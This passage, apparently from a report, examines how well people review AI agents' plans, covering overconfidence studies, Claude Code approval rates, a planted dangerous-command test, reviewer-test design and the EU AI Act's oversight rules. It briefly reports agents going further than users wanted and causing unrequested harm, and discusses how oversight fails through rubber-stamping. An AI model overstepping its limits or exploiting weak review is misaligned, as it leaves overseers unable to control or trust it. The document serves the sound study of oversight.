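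The last two rows are the most worrying. With the ordinary display, people who had accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who had accepted a right one, so they could have used their doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the new display, that difference disappeared.

These figures are very uncertain because each display had only 11 missed errors. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error runs from almost nothing to a very large effect, and the interval for the time saved includes zero. But the effects have a plausible cause, since the checklist put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, including those it had not. One participant said the tick made the agent seem "100% confident".

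People in the second and third studies checked completed work and could compare the answer against websites. Someone reviewing a plan has no result to inspect yet, so ticks could mislead them at least as easily. If the caching plan had a tick beside "clears the stored list whenever an order changes", the developer might feel surer of step 4 without having thought about refunds.

### Long and fluent explanations

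Reading more can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp had people read a case study in four parts and answer questions about it after each part. Their confidence grew with every part, but their accuracy did not increase significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

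Explanations from AI can also make people overconfident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared a language model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the model's explanations. The model's confidence matched its accuracy much better than people's confidence did, and on multiple-choice questions people were mostly overconfident. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

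Fluency may matter because people use difficulty as a warning. The hospital residents found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them, so the feeling of difficulty was some indication of their accuracy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent AI answers weaken this signal and encourage people, especially novices, to accept an answer without checking it. A developer who reads one tidy sentence about step 4 doesn't face the difficulty she would if she tried to write the step herself and discovered how many ways an order can change.

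If she isn't sure about the caching plan, she would therefore do better to ask the agent for a list of every place in the code that changes an order, which she can check, than for a longer explanation.

### Reasons against the choice

*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether people's confidence becomes more realistic when they write down evidence against their own view. In the first experiment, 68 people answered two-option general-knowledge questions. For some questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, which took about three minutes per question.

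Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, as average confidence fell by 2.3 points and accuracy rose by 4.0. The exercise may have improved people's answers as well as making them less sure, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

A second experiment with 200 people tested a shorter version, in which they chose an answer and then wrote down one or two reasons:

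| Reasons written down | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for the choice | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against the choice | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

None of these reductions was statistically significant. However, writing a reason against their choice significantly improved how closely people's stated probabilities matched their accuracy at each level of confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that writing a supporting reason made no difference because people think of those anyway. People found contrary reasons hard to produce. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for contrary reasons because those 11 wrote mostly or only supporting ones.

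In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they listed for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they listed for the rejected one (0.00). If reviewers of plans behave the same way, the developer's confidence in the cache will depend on how strong the reasons for the cache seem, and strong reasons for the index will hardly affect it.

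Asking reviewers "why is this a good plan?" on a review form would probably do little, and asking for pros and cons together might not do much more. A better question is "what is the best reason to choose the other plan?" For an important decision, listing reasons for and against both plans is worth the time. A premortem also directs attention to reasons against the plan.

### Recording confidence and learning from results

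The developer could also note how sure she is that a cache is the right approach before she opens the plan and again after reading it. If she goes from 60% to 90%, she can ask herself whether she learned something that justifies the change, such as a measurement of the database search, or only read a neat list of steps.

Asking people to record their confidence does not correct it. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants expected to solve an average of 16.0 out of 20 problems with ChatGPT. After attempting all 20, without being told which answers were wrong, they estimated that they had got 16.5 right, but their actual average was 13.0. Participants in the second study were promised a bonus for accurate estimates and still overestimated their scores by nearly four problems.

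Feedback has worked better, at least on quizzes. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, almost entirely after the first round of feedback, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about different subjects. A developer who has learned how often her judgements about databases are right may still be overconfident about payment systems.

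Feedback on plans also comes slowly. With 13 successes in 20 plans, the 95% interval for the developer's true accuracy is about 43% to 82%, so her calibration gap could be anywhere from 3 to 42 points. With 65 successes in 100 plans, the gap's range would narrow to between 11 and 30 points, but she might need months to review that many. Her record would leave out the plans she rejected and the alternatives she never tried.

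Other kinds of feedback may not affect overconfidence. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, included feedback intended to make people reflect on their own thinking while they used an AI assistant. The feedback did not significantly change how accurately they predicted their scores on a final test.

### Showing the AI's uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues also changed the wording of the AI's explanations to reflect how sure the model was. This brought people's confidence closer to the AI's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. It can only work if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. The experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which used a low-confidence label, suggests that it also may not undo the effect of a wrong answer already on the screen.

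A single confidence figure for a whole plan would be hard to use. If an agent reports that it is 80% sure of the caching plan, the developer can't tell whether it doubts that the page will become faster, that step 4 covers every change to an order, or that a cache is the right approach. Separate statements would be more useful, such as "I am fairly sure this will bring the page below one second, but I have not found the code that handles refunds." She could then look for that code. But if the agent never considered an index, she couldn't tell from its confidence whether an index would be better.

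### Doubting a good plan

Reviewers can also be underconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated their final test scores by an average that ranged from 0.5 points in the group that used AI without any special feedback to 0.9 points in the group without AI. The largest possible error was six points.

Unnecessary doubt wastes time too. Suppose that approving a plan that fails leads to ten hours of repairs, and sending back a plan that would have worked wastes two hours. Approving then loses less time on average if the plan's chance of working is above 10/12, or about 83%. The developer who is 85% sure but right in only 65% of cases would approve the plan and lose an average of 3.5 hours, when sending it back would lose 1.3. A colleague who is 75% sure but right in 90% of cases would send the plan back and lose an average of 1.8 hours, when approving it would lose 1.0.

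Making everyone less confident would help the developer but make her colleague's reviews worse. *Known Unknowns* (2015) describes a more selective method, in which people list what they don't know before they say how sure they are. The method reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and left confidence largely unchanged on subjects where people were not overconfident.

Doubt is most harmful when it leads someone to change a plan without having found a fault. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit a correct plan for setting alarms got worse results than people who could not. If the developer feels uneasy about converting the order records but cannot say why, she should leave the steps as they are and run them on a copy of the records. The result will give her a reason to approve the plan or change it.

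## Testing whether a review works

Converting a copy of the order records tests one plan. A company that relies on developers to review its agents' plans must also test whether those reviews work. The *approval rate*, the share of plans that reviewers approve, is a poor measure of this, though it is the easiest figure to collect.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose Maria and Tom each review the same 200 plans, 20 of which are poor. Maria rejects nine poor plans and one good one, while Tom rejects one poor plan and nine good ones. Both approve 95% of the plans, but Maria catches 45% of the poor ones and Tom only 5%.

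Someone who rejected ten of the 200 plans at random would also catch 5% of the poor ones on average. Tom's reviews are therefore no better than random rejection, and the company loses nine good plans because of them. Discovering this requires knowing which plans were poor.

A high approval rate is not necessarily a bad sign. If only one plan in 1,000 were poor, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of plans.

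### Approval figures for Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, which ask them to approve a single command or file change. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but careful users would also approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless. The rise from 93% could mean users pay less attention or the agent proposes fewer bad commands. The 97% also covers only prompts that people still see, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

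Some users also supervise in ways that an approval rate does not measure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often.

The 39% is good evidence that users don't simply approve every plan. It is close to the share who changed the first plan in Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet study (ten of 24 participants). But Tom rejects plans too. Anthropic does not break the figure down by reason, so it could include users who wanted a different approach, wanted one more test, or had changed their minds about the task.

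### A planted command

Anthropic also tested permission prompts with a seeded fault. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

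Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later figure is barely above the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it is hard to say how much better than chance they did. Part of the decline may also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

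The company was arguing for its own product, and approving a command is different from judging a plan. But the test is much better evidence than an approval rate, because the researchers knew what each tester should have done.

### A test for plans

A company could test its plan reviews in six steps:

1. Collect realistic plans by giving the agent real requests from past projects. Most of the plans should be sound, so that the test also shows how often reviewers reject or spoil a good one.
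2. Plant two kinds of fault. Some plans should fail, such as a caching plan that forgets refunds. Others should work but be clearly worse than an available alternative, such as a caching plan for a page that needs only an index.
3. Have experts compare each second-best plan with its alternative, without telling them which one the agent wrote. Drop any case on which they disagree.
4. Assign reviewers at random to the designs under test. One group might see the agent's plan at once, another might write down a goal and constraints first, and a third might see a rival plan beside it.
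5. Record which alternatives and classes of alternatives the reviewers consider, what they change, how long they take, how confident they are and what they finally choose.
6. Run the same tasks with the AI alone and with people who have no AI.

Realistic faults make a better test of a review because artificial ones may be easier to spot. Anthropic's automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of action, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

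The experts are needed because some choices have no right answer. In Case 4 of the storm experiment, the northern route saved fuel and the southern one was more cautious, so neither choice counted as a mistake.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons shows why assignment should be random. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

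Before the test begins, the company should name the reviewer's final choice as the main measure. If it can pick from five measures afterwards, one of them will probably favour the new design by luck. The other measures help to explain the result. For example, a reviewer who accepts the caching plan after considering an index has a different problem from one who never thought of an index.

### Why the test needs two baselines

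Suppose developers who review an agent's plans end up with the best plan in 65% of cases. If developers without AI do so in 50% of cases, the agent has helped them. But if the agent's own plans are the best ones in 70% of cases, the company would still do better to skip the review.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found this pattern on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the differences in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone mean that the average person working with AI would score higher than about 74% of people working alone. But the average score of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would be higher than about 59% of the scores of people working with AI. A study that only compared people working with AI to people working alone would have reported a success.

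Their 2026 analysis of generative AI found a similar pattern, but most of its results could not show how the combination compared with the better of the two.

That comparison is slightly biased against the combination. Researchers use the results to pick the better of the two, and luck can affect which one scores higher, so the winner's score tends to slightly overstate its true performance. A company can avoid this bias by choosing its baseline in advance. For a plan mode, the natural baseline is the agent carrying out its plans without review.

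The experiment by He and colleagues included a baseline in which nobody could intervene, and the assistant got 54% of the errands right. Without that baseline, it would be hard to interpret the 47% that people got right when they could edit the plans but not the actions.

The baseline without AI matters most for plans that are only second-best. If 70% of reviewers accept the caching plan and 65% of developers who never see the plan also choose a cache, the agent accounts for only about five of those 70 percentage points. Without the baseline, the agent would seem to have kept all of those reviewers from thinking of an index.

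### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new design reduces the share of reviewers who accept a poor plan from 40% to 10%. These were the rates for the automatic and sketching groups in Case 3 of the storm experiment. If each reviewer judges one poor plan, a standard formula gives the number of reviewers per design:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

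Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which finds a difference 1 time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 31.5, so each design needs about 32 reviewers.

Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small groups, needs about 38 pilots per group. With ten per group, it would have detected a fall this large only about 15% of the time.

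Smaller improvements require many more reviewers. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 82 per design, and a fall from 40% to 30% takes about 356. A company comparing four designs and hoping to halve the number of accepted poor plans would need more than 300 reviewers.

### Several plans per reviewer

Giving each reviewer several plans reduces the number of people needed, but by less than it might seem. If four people each judge eight poor plans, the company gets 32 judgements. However, a careless reviewer will probably be careless with all eight. If each reviewer judges *m* poor plans, and *r* is the correlation between judgements by the same person, then:

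effective number of judgements = total judgements / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.3, the 32 judgements provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The company would need about 13 reviewers per design, each judging eight poor plans, to match 32 people who judged one each. If the correlation were 1, having reviewers judge eight plans each would provide no more information than having them judge one plan each.

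Repetition also changes how people review. Someone who has found one forgotten refund will look for the next, so reviewers are unprepared only for the first planted fault. The company should therefore put the plans in a different random order for each person and report the results for the first fault separately. It should also use a variety of plans, because any eight plans may be unusually easy or hard, and adding reviewers only makes the result for those eight more precise.

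### Rare faults and reviewers who know about the test

Researchers often make a large share of the test plans poor so that there are enough faults to count. Poor plans may be much rarer at work, which can change how people review them. Data & Society points out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

Objecting is also less rewarding when faults are rare. When one plan in ten is poor, Maria is right in nine of her ten objections. If only one plan in 200 were poor and she stayed equally good at telling good plans from poor ones, she would be right in only about 29% of her objections. She might reasonably start to doubt herself and object less often.

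A test with many poor plans may therefore overstate how many faults reviewers would catch at work. But a test with a realistic share of poor plans can require a very large number of reviews. If one plan in 200 is poor, the company would need 6,400 reviews per design to get 32 reviews of poor plans. Anthropic dealt with this in its study by showing each of its many testers one dangerous command among ordinary ones.

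People who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, or they may care less because their mistakes have no consequences. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own code. Their 13.6% could therefore be too high or too low for developers reviewing changes to their own projects.

With its developers' general consent, a company could instead plant occasional faults in the plans they review during normal work, and reveal each fault before the agent acts on it. It could also have experts recheck some of the plans that reviewers approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where people agreed with the AI to check for rubber-stamping, and asking people to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree.

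Such an audit needs no planted faults, but it compares reviewers imprecisely. Maria's 190 approvals include 11 poor plans and Tom's include 19, so a random sample of 50 approvals from each would contain about three poor plans for Maria and five for Tom. Chance could easily hide that difference. The audit should also include rejected plans, or it will miss the nine good ones that Tom turned down.

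### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. An agent that speeds up a web shop would not normally count as high-risk, but one that plans how to sort job applications could.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that the person must be able to override the system, not just be present. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent, trained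 staff with enough authority.

The AI Act's requirement on automation bias is modest, since people can be aware of a bias and still have it. In the experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, telling people to be unbiased did not make them judge evidence more fairly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also criticise the Act's focus on providers, which they think does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can explain automation bias on the approval screen, but the employer decides how much time a recruiter has to review each plan.

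Article 14 also does not mention alternatives. Suppose an agent proposes to reject every applicant with a gap in their employment history and rank the rest. The recruiter must be able to override that plan, but the article does not explicitly require anyone to show her another way of sorting the applications.

None of this applies yet. The duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

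### Checklists and experiments

The delay happened partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways auditors might check human oversight. One is a checklist. Auditors could ask whether the overseer has heard about the tendency to trust AI too much, has had training and has a stop button, and Tom could pass every item.

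The other way is to run an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers count how often the overseers notice bad outputs and correctly override them. This would distinguish Maria from Tom, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Auditors would also have to decide whether to repeat the experiment after every update to the AI or change of staff.

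Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend its choice afterwards as the best possible. For some requirements, such as fairness, auditors may not agree on which outputs are wrong.

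### Ben Green's objection

In 2022, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 such policies. They depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms effectively, but he concluded from the research that people mostly cannot. An agency can then defend using a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks its decisions.

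That person may also take the blame when the system fails. Data & Society describes the same risk for users of AI agents, who can become "moral crumple zones" that take responsibility for failures others helped cause. An approval prompt or pause button only looks like supervision if the user cannot tell what the agent has done.

Green would require an agency to justify why an algorithm is appropriate before using one, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence.

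One reply is that Green's evidence counts against poorly designed oversight more than against oversight in general. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, judge oversight by whether it reduces risk, which they argue depends on the system's technical design, the individual overseer and the working environment. All three can be improved, but an agency that relies on this reply still has to show that it has improved them enough.

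In a policy brief, Walter (2023) accepts much of Green's evidence and so recommends using human monitors only where they have proved effective for the case in question. This rule is demanding because, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes, compliance criteria are hard to turn into tests and standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

Another reply is that a flawed check can be better than none. If the company would have used the agent without reviews, Maria's reviews prevented nine poor plans from going ahead. Green's objection is strongest when a company uses an agent only because someone will check every plan. If that was why managers let this agent change customer records, the 11 poor plans Maria approved went ahead because the managers relied on her.

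Given evidence that people review badly, Anthropic instead gave most of the checking to a second model. Its article still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice assumes people review more carefully when the stakes are high, which the study with 1,053 testers did not examine.
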